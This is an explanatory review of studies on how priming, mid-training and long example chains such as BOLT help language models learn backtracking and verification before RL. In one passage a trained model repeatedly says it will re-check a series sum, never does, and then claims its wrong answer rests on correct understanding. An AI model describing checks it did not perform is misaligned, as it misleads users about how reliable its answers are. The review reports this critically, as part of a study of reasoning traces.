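They gave Claude 1,200 Countdown puzzles for each of five mixtures of behaviours and told it to use only the behaviours in that mixture. For the backtracking-only set, for example, the instructions forbade checking answers, setting subgoals and working back from the target. They fine-tuned on 1,000 traces from each set, with five passes through the examples, and kept the other 200 for evaluation. Each model then went through the same 250 steps of RL as before.

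Two more sets served as controls, and another contained only wrong answers. The sample texts in the table are invented and shorter than real traces.

| Priming set | Sample text for 3, 6, 7 and target 24 |
|---|---|
| Backtracking only | "3 × 6 = 18, and 18 + 7 = 25. I'll drop this and go back to the start. 7 − 3 = 4, and 4 × 6 = 24." |
| Backtracking and verification | "3 × 6 + 7 = 25, which is not 24. Back to the start. (7 − 3) × 6 = 24, which matches the target." |
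| Backtracking and subgoal setting | "First I want a 4. 7 − 6 + 3 = 4, but that uses up every number. Going back, 7 − 3 = 4 leaves the 6." |
| Backtracking and backward chaining | "24 is 8 × 3, so 6 and 7 must make 8. They can't, so I'll go back. 24 is also 4 × 6, so 3 and 7 must make 4." |
| All four behaviours | A mixture of the lines above |
| Empty chain (control) | No reasoning at all |
| Filler chain (control) | Placeholder tokens, as many as in the trace with all four behaviours |
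| Wrong answers only | "3 × 6 + 7 = 25, which is not 24. Going back, 6 × 7 − 3 = 39, which is not 24. My answer is (6 − 3) × 7." |

All five mixtures include backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining would have been enough without it. The label "backtracking only" is also hard to take literally, because a model that abandons a path has in some way judged that the path failed, even if it doesn't write that down.

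| Model and priming | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| Qwen, no priming | about 60% |
| Llama, no priming | about 30% |
| Llama, empty chain or filler chain | about 30–35% |
| Llama, examples with the behaviours | as high as unprimed Qwen, or higher |
| Llama, all four behaviours but only wrong answers | the same as with correct answers |

A thousand examples were enough to close the gap between the models. Priming with backtracking also helped Qwen, though it had much less room to improve.

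### What RL keeps and drops

In the Llama model primed with Claude's examples of all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more frequent during RL, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But when Gandhi and colleagues primed a model with only backtracking and one of these two, the second behaviour survived, so its fading in the first model does not mean it was useless. Subgoal setting and backward chaining probably faded because verification and backtracking together were enough to solve most puzzles, and a Countdown solution of two or three moves needs little planning.

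Qwen also changed how it checked its work. Midway through training, it wrote its checks out in words, such as noting that 8 × 35 gives 280, which is too high. Later, it listed attempts until one worked, without commenting on the failures. A classifier that looks for explicit statements will miss these later checks, so its count of checks can fall even if the model searches as much as before.

Kim and colleagues tested how reliable such counts are by giving the same prompt to a stronger classifier, Gemini-2.5-Pro, and comparing its counts on 80 traces with a human rater's and GPT-5.2's. The table gives the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

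| Behaviour | Agreement with a human | Agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Backtracking | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Subgoal setting | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Backward chaining | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The classifier and the human agreed closely on verification and backtracking but much less on the other two, so the finding that RL strengthens verification and backtracking is better supported than the finding that it drops the others.

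The counts also depend on the definitions. Gandhi and colleagues counted each behaviour separately, so a sentence such as "25 is not 24, so back to 18" can count as both a check and a backtrack. The classifier in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) gives each step of a trace exactly one label, and a step that finds a failure and changes course counts only as backtracking. The same trace can therefore score lower on verification under the second method, and counts from different papers are not comparable.

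*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counted reflective steps in the traces of four reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems, and found that their frequency did not reliably increase with the difficulty of the problem. Kim and colleagues, however, found more questions, disagreements and changes of approach in DeepSeek-R1's traces on harder problems. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues counted a different group of behaviours.

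Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of a gain comes from the four behaviours. They took an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and, while it was writing, strengthened an internal signal linked to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". This raised its Countdown score from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four behaviours became more frequent. In their statistical model, the counted behaviours accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement (an effect of 0.066, against 0.228 from everything else). The true share may be larger, since noisy counts make a behaviour look less important than it is, but the four categories probably still leave out much of what makes a trace succeed.

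### Does behaviour matter more than correct answers?

Llama learned just as well from examples that all ended in a wrong answer as from the ordinary ones. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the presence of the behaviours, not access to correct solutions, makes improvement through RL possible.

The conclusion holds for final answers, but it is weaker as a claim about correctness in general, because a trace can end with a wrong answer and still be mostly right. In the invented example above, 3 × 6 + 7 is 25, and 25 is not 24. A model trained on this trace learns from correct arithmetic and checks, and only the last line is wrong. RL then rewards correct answers, which teaches the model what a correct last line looks like.

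A later study found the same thing with a different source of examples. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on each of several puzzles. They collected the trained models' traces on new problems, split them by whether the answer was right, and used each group to prime a fresh copy of the starting model before RL. Wrong-answer traces led to changes similar to those from right-answer traces on every task that could be compared except one, a logic puzzle about statements that refer to each other. With a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the two kinds of priming led to scores of 37.5% and 40.5%. Most of these traces contained little backtracking, so the result extends beyond the four behaviours. It suggests that a short round of priming teaches a way of working and very little about the answers.

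The examples can be wrong only up to a point. When Cai and colleagues paired each trace with the wrong puzzle, RL achieved almost nothing.

### What the controls rule out

The filler chain tests whether priming helps simply because a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with it, so the extra tokens alone did not help. Wei and colleagues likewise found no gain from putting rows of dots in a prompt. Priming can also remove useful behaviours. The empty chain made Qwen worse because Qwen stopped producing the behaviours it already had.

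Neither control contains any reasoning, though. A better comparison would be ordinary solutions that go straight to the right answer, which would teach the puzzle, the arithmetic and the format without any abandoned attempts. If these worked as well as Claude's examples, the behaviours would not explain why those examples help.

In a later study, Kim and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct write two sets of examples for the same 600 puzzles, all with correct answers, and used 500 of each for fine-tuning before RL. In one set, a single voice solves the puzzle step by step. In the other, two to four characters discuss it and correct each other. After 150 steps of RL, Llama-3.2-3B scored 40% when fine-tuned on the dialogues and about 18% when fine-tuned on the single-voice examples. At step 40, Qwen-2.5-3B scored 38% with the dialogues and 28% with the single voice, but the same model without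 this fine-tuning eventually caught up.

Kim and colleagues credit the conversational form, but judging by their sample, the dialogues also seem to contain more failed attempts and recoveries, which Gandhi and colleagues would expect to help. In the sample dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32 and start to recalculate, while the monologue goes straight to the solution and confirms it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that correct, well-formatted reasoning on the same puzzles was not enough for Llama.

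Cai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying only the number of backtracks. A program generated the examples by searching Countdown puzzles and adding a chosen number of wrong branches to the correct solution. After RL, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 37.6% when its examples had no backtracks and 63.0% when each had exactly one. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 38.9% and 69.7%. The two models scored fairly close to each other when trained on the same examples, which supports the idea that the difference in the original experiment came from habits that a model can learn through short training.

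Qwen reached 47.9% with RL alone, so it did worse when first primed with perfect solutions, which appear to teach a model not to search. Priming it with an empty chain had a similar effect.

### Other explanations for Llama's failure

Park and colleagues offer a different reason for Llama's poor results, which is that it gets stuck collecting points for format. In their version of the task, the correct format earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns another 0.9. Suppose the model can either answer at once or reason at length first. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer and $f$ the chance of a correct format. Reasoning pays only if

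$$0.9\,(p_{\text{long}} - p_{\text{short}}) > 0.1\,(f_{\text{short}} - f_{\text{long}})$$

If long traces break the format half of the time and short answers never do, reasoning must raise accuracy by more than 5.6 percentage points to earn more reward than a quick guess. A model that solves only a few percent of puzzles may not gain that much from reasoning, and RL would then teach it to stop reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues used almost the same reward, so their models could have had the same problem.

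Park and colleagues saw this in their smaller models, which often learned the format first and dropped the chain of thought. Only some runs recovered. Llama-3.2-3B did not recover with four attempts per puzzle. With eight, it recovered in two of three runs, but then usually guessed one expression and filled the remaining space with repetitions or nonsense. This fits the original result, where Llama without priming scored about the same as Llama trained on empty chains.

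A short round of SFT solved the problem. After 50 small updates, RL on Llama went much as it did on Qwen. Park and colleagues suspect that Llama had simply needed more practice with the format. But their examples also show the model trying again. Each contains between two and four random wrong expressions before the correct one, and for the 3, 6, 7 puzzle one could look like this:

```
3 + 6 + 7 = 16 (Incorrect). 6 * 7 - 3 = 39 (Incorrect).
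(7 - 3) * 6 = 24 (Correct).
```

Every attempt comes with a check, and every failed check leads to a new attempt, so the experiment doesn't separate the format from the behaviour. It does show that the examples can be very crude. Random guesses, each followed by a label, were enough without the explanations that Claude wrote.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) found another difference between the models. Its RL method, which needs no answer key, worked on Qwen2.5 models that had only been pretrained, but not on the equivalent Llama 3 models. Qwen could already follow instructions such as putting the final answer in a box, and it answered the same question consistently, while Llama's answers varied too much for training to converge. The method did work on an instruction-tuned Llama model.

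This probably accounts for part of the gap, but not for the effect of backtracking. Cai and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, and a single backtrack in each example still added more than 25 points for both.

Qwen can also get past 60%. Park and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B for 1,635 steps without priming, and in the runs that escaped the format trap, it solved 99% of three-number puzzles and 81% of four-number ones. So priming mainly saves time for Qwen. Llama without priming did not learn to use its reasoning even with help to escape the trap, so for Llama the examples seem to do more than speed up training.

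The choice of puzzles affects the scores too. Park and colleagues examined the data from TinyZero, the code Gandhi and colleagues built their experiments on. They sorted solutions into 114 patterns, such as adding all the numbers or dividing one by a difference. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles, 18 of the patterns did not solve a single puzzle, while puzzles that need only addition and subtraction were very common. When they trained Qwen on this data, it failed to learn most of the four-number patterns reliably. A model can therefore do well on the usual Countdown test and still fail to find the more awkward solutions.

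### More backtracks and other tasks

Cai and colleagues tested whether using more than one backtrack per example helps further. They used three tasks, again fine-tuning on examples from a program before RL. Their Countdown puzzles have four to six numbers, which makes them harder than the original ones. In Arc-1D, the model has to work out the rule that turns one row of coloured cells into another. The table gives the share of problems solved after RL.

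| Backtracks per example | Arc-1D, Qwen 3B | Arc-1D, Llama 3B | Countdown, Qwen 3B | Countdown, Llama 3B | Sudoku, Qwen 3B | Sudoku, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 91.5% | 38.9% | 37.6% | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| One | 86.9% | 85.3% | 69.7% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 23.4% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 87.2% | 60.8% | 48.2% | 28.9% | 25.2% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 82.6% | 32.4% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 26.9% |

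Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking in the examples. The evidence is good on Arc-1D and Countdown, where the best number of backtracks for each task was the same for both models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. A newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, also did best on Countdown with one backtrack, scoring 47.6% against 35.2% with none. On Sudoku, the small Qwen's scores jump between zero and 28.9%, so some runs must have collapsed and the best number is uncertain. The results still suggest that backtracking is not useful in itself. It hurt slightly on Arc-1D, where a model primed with backtrack-free solutions already got nine in ten problems right.

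Cai and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary mathematics, where no program can list the possible mistakes. As in the original experiment, a stronger model, here Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote the examples. It rewrote the worked solutions of the MATH problem set so that each included one mistake, a sentence recognising it and a return to the correct path. After priming and RL, a model with half a billion parameters solved 25.7% of the problems, compared with 20.8% when it was primed on the original solutions. The gain is modest and comes from one very small model. The stronger model may also have improved the solutions in other ways while rewriting them.

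*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes research on mathematics in which reflection mostly confirmed the answer a model had already reached and rarely changed it. Including reflective traces in the training data still made the model's first attempts more accurate, so examples of checking may be useful even if the checks seldom catch errors.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, looked at mathematics and science problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve only after RL. They measured how much each of six behaviours contributed to these successes, and found that verification, backtracking and backward chaining contributed very little. They then took the training questions that the model still failed on all four attempts, about 29% of the total, and asked it to revise its answers.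 The model corrected its answers to 7% of them when told only that it was wrong, and 55% when given another model's step-by-step critique of its solution. In Countdown, a model that knows it has missed the target can try another combination, but in harder mathematics it also has to find its mistake.

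## Continued pre-training on web text selected for reasoning behaviour

Claude's examples were all Countdown puzzles, and the models were then trained on Countdown with RL. Gandhi and colleagues worried that behaviours taught this way might not carry over to other problems. In a second intervention, they replaced the Countdown examples with continued pre-training on mathematical text in which the four behaviours appear more often than usual.

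### The OpenWebMath experiment

They first had Qwen-2.5-32B count each behaviour in 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two large collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare, which fits the premise behind Stream of Search.

They then used the same classifier to build two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one showing the behaviours and a control showing almost none of them. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a first-person thought and an answer. Each finished set has 8.3 million tokens. The invented samples below show the difference using the same question, how to factor x² + 7x + 12.

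| Set | Sample thought |
|---|---|
| Behaviour-rich | "I need two numbers with product 12 and sum 7. 2 and 6 add up to 8, so they fail. 3 and 4 add up to 7. Multiplying out (x + 3)(x + 4) gives x² + 7x + 12, so this is right." |
| Control | "The numbers 3 and 4 have product 12 and sum 7, so the factors are (x + 3) and (x + 4)." |

Gandhi and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama-3.2-3B on either the behaviour-rich text or the control set, then ran RL on Countdown. The model trained on the behaviour-rich text did about as well as Qwen and kept using the behaviours throughout RL. The control model improved only a little, and its traces resembled those of the unmodified Llama.

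Format and size don't explain the gap, since they are the same in both sets. But the sets differ in more than the selection of documents. Gandhi and colleagues write that the rewriting preserved whatever behaviours the source document had, but according to their appendix, the prompt for the behaviour-rich set explicitly asked Qwen to include these behaviours, while the prompt for the control set did not. Qwen may therefore have added some of the checks and false starts itself, and the experiment can't show how much a model would learn from the selected pages in their original form. Pages with checks and false starts probably also contain more worked problems than other pages.

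Even so, the result adds evidence of transfer that priming could not. The text was about mathematics in general and the test was a number game, so the model must have carried the reasoning habits from one to the other.

Later papers sometimes conflate the two interventions. Sprague and colleagues cite the work as "continual pre-training on backtracking examples", but the backtracking examples were the Countdown solutions that Claude wrote for SFT. The continued pre-training used rewritten web pages selected for all four behaviours. Qu describes the continued pre-training experiment correctly.

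### Reflection in ordinary pre-training

Models pick up some of these habits even from unselected text. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) tested 40 checkpoints, saved at different points in training, of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The six sets of problems covered mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. Each prompt included a chain of thought with a deliberate mistake, followed by the word "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 pairings of a checkpoint with a problem set, the model recovered and gave the right answer at least once. When the faulty chain was the model's own, it did so in 154.

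One recovery is an easy standard to meet, and Essential AI counted every right answer as a recovery, even if the model never mentioned the mistake. The trend with the compute used for pre-training is more informative. With inserted mistakes, accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. With the models' own mistakes, the correlations were mostly much lower, from 0.09 to 0.69. The rate at which models explicitly pointed out a mistake rose more steadily, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.88, so models seem to learn to notice their errors before they learn to fix them.

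Adding "Wait," to the prompt also made models more likely to mention the mistake, and adding "Wait, I made a mistake" raised their accuracy well above what it was without a cue.

RL has to start from what a model writes without a cue. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that pretrained models reflected on their own reasoning in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500. At that rate, about 2.4% of groups of four attempts would contain any reflection.

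### Mid-training on billions of tokens

Model developers now often add a stage called mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pre-training and post-training (the final fine-tuning and RL). Mid-training usually uses more specialised text than pre-training, such as mathematics, code and instructions, and more data than fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 100 to 500 billion tokens as typical. Even 100 billion tokens is about 12,000 times as much text as one of Gandhi and colleagues' sets.

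*OctoThinker* tested whether mid-training could make Llama respond to RL as well as Qwen does. Its first experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text before RL on mathematics problems. FineMath-4plus, a high-scoring part of FineMath, barely improved the result, and the model's answers became repetitive until they hit the length limit. MegaMath-Web-Pro, another collection of mathematical web pages, led to large gains.

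The choice of text clearly mattered, but the selection had little to do with reasoning behaviour. To build a larger version of the better collection, the OctoThinker team had Llama-3.1-70B grade sample pages from 0 to 5 by how useful they are for studying mathematics. They trained a classifier on the grades, used it to select pages, and had the same model clean up the text.

They then varied the mixture and the amount of text. Replacing a tenth of the web text with worked problems improved the results after RL when the solutions were long reasoning traces, but not when they were short. The long traces also made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy. A more detailed prompt and a length limit that rose in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens fixed this for the 400 steps they ran. Models with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before RL, but the model with 100 billion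 did better after it.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and then 20 billion tokens of one of three mixtures. The first stage raised the 3B model's average on four mathematics tests from 10.6% to 21.7%. After the second stage, the model trained on the mixture with long reasoning traces scored 23.5%, and the model trained on a mix of long and short solutions scored 27.3%. After RL, the long-trace model did best, about level with Qwen2.5-3B. Its mixture was 30% long reasoning traces, half of them from a set distilled from DeepSeek models. Part of the improvement may therefore come from distillation, which selecting web pages alone could not provide.

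OctoThinker's results are weaker than *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests when it cites them as showing that Llama failed because it lacked self-correction habits. Llama gained a little from RL even without mid-training, and the experiments changed the training text without isolating those habits. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of two matched sets is better evidence for the role of behaviour, although it is far smaller.

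*Olmo 3* (2025) follows Gandhi and colleagues more directly, using a mid-training dataset built around seven reasoning abilities. Its tasks include debugging a program and reconstructing a mathematics problem from its answer. The paper calls the second task backtracking, though it is closer to what Gandhi and colleagues call backward chaining.

### Thoughts inserted into web text

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, a strong reasoning model, insert thoughts at suitable points in passages from general and mathematical web pages, keeping the original text. They then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the result and another on a similar amount of raw text. They also trained some models with RL on web text. During RL, the model reads the start of a passage, writes a thought and predicts what comes next, and gpt-oss-120b judges whether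 the prediction is close enough to the original.

All the models then received the same RL training on mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests and one science test.

| Preparation of Llama-3-8B | Tokens | Before final RL | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Raw web text | 10.5 billion | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Web text with thoughts | 10.5 billion | 22.2% | 34.8% |
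| Web text with thoughts, then RL on web text | 8.7 billion | 33.5% | 37.9% |

Training on raw text raised both scores, but the final RL added 6 or 7 points with or without it. After training on text with inserted thoughts, RL added nearly 13 points. This is the clearest evidence here that the kind of text can change how much a model gains from RL as well as its score before RL.

The untrained Llama solved only 1.2% of GSM8K problems, whereas the closely related Llama-3.1-8B solved 55% in *OctoThinker* when its prompt contained eight worked examples. So some of the gain from inserted thoughts probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers in a form that a program can read. The thoughts also came from a much stronger model, so this method too is partly distillation.

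Qwen3-8B already reasoned well, and its mean over five scores fell from 59.0% to 47.4% after training on raw text and to 42.9% after training on text with thoughts. (These means are calculated from the individual scores. The averages printed in the paper are lower.) A short stage of RL on web text brought the mean back to 59.5%. Tan and colleagues do not report scores for Qwen after the final RL, so it is unclear whether the preparation would have helped later.

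### How much of the gain comes from extra training

Mid-training gives a model new habits and more practice in the subject. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of practice in chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. Models that predicted human games better after pre-training scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The pattern was similar for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Nobody had selected the games for reasoning habits, so some of the benefit of OctoThinker's 220 billion tokens probably comes simply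 from more training.

Mid-training can also give a model a lead that lasts through RL without making RL more effective. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model started about two points ahead of the comparison model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and kept that lead through 20 steps of RL. Neither model's score changed much.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* separates the stages more cleanly, using models with 100 million parameters and computer-generated word problems. After pre-training on problems with two to ten arithmetic operations, the models had a fixed compute budget to split between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Spending most or all of the budget on mid-training worked best for new problems of that length. For problems with 15 to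 20 operations, longer than any in training, spending 80% on RL worked best. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these longer problems.

Another experiment in the same study tested how much pre-training exposure to a setting is enough for RL to work there. In pre-training, the models saw long problems in one setting (such as animals in a zoo) but only two-operation problems in a second setting (such as teachers in a school). If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training text or less, RL could not teach the models to solve longer problems there. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. This threshold is for exposure to a subject and may not apply to a habit such as backtracking.

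### Broad text or a narrow set of examples

Claude's examples and the selected web text both brought Llama to about Qwen's level on Countdown, but the examples took far less data and computation. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 1,000 examples would contain a million tokens, an eighth of the web set. Gandhi and colleagues also had to search for suitable pages, and their initial count alone took at least 800,000 answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. Web text's main advantage should be that it prepares a model for many kinds of problem, but they ran RL only on Countdown, so they did not measure this.

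Priming also requires researchers to know the target task in advance, and fine-tuning can narrow what a model tries. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares RL run directly on unfinished pre-training checkpoints with RL after SFT on correct solutions. According to Qu's summary, RL after SFT mostly made the model more likely to give answers it already favoured, whereas direct RL could also increase the number of problems it solved at least once in many tries. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that priming Qwen with perfect solutions hurt its performance, though it is weaker evidence about examples that contain mistakes and recoveries.

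In Qu's experiments with digit strings, some models had learned to rotate the digits but never to add to them. RL achieved nothing with any of these models after 100 worked examples that combined the two operations. After 300 examples, RL brought them to between 17% and 40%, far below the models that had learned both operations beforehand. A small set of examples may therefore be enough for a model that knows the mathematics but rarely goes back over its work, while a model that also lacks the mathematics probably needs the broader web text.

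## Ten example chains used as prompts: BOLT

The smallest training sets described so far held about a hundred worked examples. *BOLT* (2025), short for bootstrapping long chain-of-thought, started from ten and used them only as prompts. Pang, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research showed the examples to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which then wrote long traces for many new questions. They filtered the traces, fine-tuned three models on the 220,000 that remained, and finished with preference training.

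OpenAI's o1 had shown what a model can do when it writes a long trace before each answer. Most attempts to reproduce it distilled o1 or similar models, which doesn't explain how to build such a model in the first place. Most also covered only mathematics, or mathematics and code, whereas Pang and colleagues wanted long reasoning for all kinds of questions. They first tried to get long traces from ordinary models through instructions alone, then by having one model act and another judge it. Neither worked reliably, but putting worked examples in the prompt did.

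### What the examples contain

Each example has a question, a long passage of internal thoughts and a solution. Markers separate the thoughts from the solution so that a program can tell them apart. The thoughts show four actions, which Pang and colleagues call problem analysis, planning, branching and reflection. Branching means trying another approach, so it overlaps with backtracking, and reflection includes verification. A chain of this kind for the 3, 6, 7 puzzle could look like this (the text is invented):

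| Part of the chain | Text |
|---|---|
| Problem analysis | "I have to make 24 from 3, 6 and 7, using each number at most once." |
| Planning | "I could get close to 24 and adjust, or I could split 24 into factors. I'll try getting close." |
| Reflection | "3 × 6 = 18, and adding 7 gives 25, which is one too many. 18 − 7 = 11 is further off." |
| Branching | "So I'll look at factors. 24 is 4 × 6, I have the 6, and 7 − 3 = 4." |
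| Reflection | "(7 − 3) × 6 = 24, and each number appears once." |
| Solution | "(7 − 3) × 6 = 24" |

Pang and colleagues write that they created the ten examples, but they do not say who wrote the text or whether a model helped. They say that training in one experiment used no human-annotated data and no data from proprietary models except for these examples, so the examples could have come from either source. If a model like o1 had drafted them, some of its style would have passed into the 220,000 traces that imitate them.

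### Showing a behaviour and training it in

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the traces from prompts that each contained some of the ten examples and a new question. This in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the model writes its usual short chains whenever the examples are left out of the prompt.

Fine-tuning removes this dependence. Let $x$ be a question, $E$ the examples in the prompt, $z$ the thoughts and $y$ the solution. The 70B model writes the data and another model with weights $\theta$ learns from it:

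$$(z,y)\sim p_{\text{70B}}(\,\cdot\mid E,\,x) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(z,y\mid x)$$

The 70B model writes with the examples $E$ in its prompt, but the training loss leaves them out. The trained model therefore has to produce the long chain from the question alone, and the behavior that the prompt elicited becomes its default.

The method needs a model that can imitate the examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not reliably write long traces from the same kind of prompt. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that example chains in the prompt helped only the largest models. A small model has to learn to write long traces through fine-tuning on text that a larger model wrote.

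### Choosing the questions

Pang and colleagues took their questions from nine public collections of instructions, including ShareGPT, MathInstruct and OrcaMath. They kept only the opening question of each conversation. Discarding the answers was important for their purpose because some of these collections contain answers written by GPT-4.

They then marked every question yes or no on seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. They used the number of yeses as a measure of difficulty and dropped the questions below a threshold. The 3, 6, 7 puzzle would probably get a yes for specificity and problem-solving, but not for creativity or real-world application.

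Finally, a language model sorted the questions by topic, and Pang and colleagues sampled from the topics to get a broader mixture. Coding and mathematics questions still dominated. They tend to be harder, and the public collections contain many of them.

### What the filter judges

Simple rules then removed responses that did not follow the format of the examples. A reward model, trained to predict how good people would find an answer, scored the rest. Pang and colleagues discarded everything below the 30th percentile and kept the highest-scoring response.

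The reward model scored only the final solution, not the thoughts. Pang and colleagues explain that no reward model for long thoughts existed, and that training one would have required the data they were trying to make. A trace could therefore contain the error 18 + 7 = 26, still reach (7 − 3) × 6, and score as well as a trace with no mistakes. The filter also didn't compare solutions with known answers, so a well-presented wrong solution could pass. This cannot happen when a program checks a Countdown expression.

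The fine-tuned model therefore learns to write thoughts that look like the examples and tend to come before good solutions. The selection does not check whether the thoughts helped produce the solution.

Two of the sample outputs that Pang and colleagues print from their trained models show how much the quality of the thoughts can vary. In a coding task, the model had to combine a list of up to a million numbers. It began with a program that tries every possible subset, rejected it as far too slow, and replaced it with a short program that gives the right result, though the model's explanation of why it works is muddled.

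The other task was to sum an infinite series beginning 5/(3²·7²) + 9/(7²·11²). Each term is one eighth of the difference between two reciprocal squares, so nearly everything cancels and the exact sum is 1/72, or about 0.014. The model wrote several times that it would re-evaluate the series or correct its approach, but it never did the algebra. It answered 0.084, about six times the correct value, and added a note that the result rested on a correct understanding. A classifier that counts reflective sentences would find many in this trace.

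### Fine-tuning and online training

Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 220,000 traces, passing through the data four times. The two smaller models took about six hours on eight H100 GPUs, and the 70B model took about five hours on 64.

The last stage is online training, in which the model learns from its own new attempts. In each round, the model generates eight responses to each of 33,000 hard questions. A reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scores the solutions, and a rule adds credit for correct formatting. The best and worst responses to each question form a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

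Scoring attempts with a reward model avoids the cold-start problem of RL with right-or-wrong rewards. The scores are graded, so eight attempts at a question will almost always have a best and a worst, even if all of them are wrong. But the training can only be as good as the reward model's scores. Using a reward model also means that BOLT does not test whether long chains make RL with checked answers more effective, which is what the Countdown experiments tested.

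### The scores

Pang and colleagues tested the models on five benchmarks. The problems in MATH-500 and ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, have definite right answers. MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard contain open questions, many of them from real users, and a language model grades the answers. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model on a five-level scale, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. Pang and colleagues used Arena-Hard-SC, a version that corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

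All three models improved across the benchmarks. The scores over the course of training, which Pang and colleagues plot for the 8B model, rose a lot after fine-tuning and then kept rising during online training. They give exact figures for the 8B models on two benchmarks:

| Model | Online training | Arena-Hard-SC | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without BOLT | None | 18.3 | 32.1 |
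| BOLT, from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 |
| BOLT, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| BOLT, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RLOO | 39.7 | 38.6 |
| BOLT, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | REINFORCE | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| BOLT, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | PPO | 37.4 | 35.1 |
| BOLT, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO with a different reward model | 51.6 | 49.2 |

REINFORCE is the simplest form of RL, and RLOO is a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Pang and colleagues think DPO did better than these and PPO because the reward model's scores are noisy. DPO learns only from the highest- and lowest-scored of the eight attempts, where the difference in quality is most likely to be real, while the other methods also learn from the attempts in between, where it is less certain.

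Switching the reward model to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (last row) added 7.5 points on Arena-Hard-SC but made the answers about a third longer. Pang and colleagues kept ArmoRM because they preferred short answers and did not want to benefit from a judge's liking for long ones. This cautious choice lowered their main result. The 7.5-point gain also shows that the score depends a good deal on the reward model.

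A more general problem with these two benchmarks is that BOLT's online training pushes a model towards answers that one language model scores highly, and another language model then grades the result. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) argues that such benchmarks reward style over factual accuracy. Correcting for length and formatting helps, but a judge may also give higher scores to a confident tone or a familiar structure. The gains on MATH-500 and ZebraLogic are better evidence of reasoning because answers on those benchmarks are either right or wrong.

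### How much is due to the long chains?

The 8B model gained nearly 26 points on Arena-Hard-SC, but learning to write long thoughts was only one of the changes. The model also learned from the answers of a model almost nine times its size, a reward model selected the best of those answers, and the 8B model was then trained further against a reward model. Any of these three changes could raise the score of a model that answers without writing long thoughts first.

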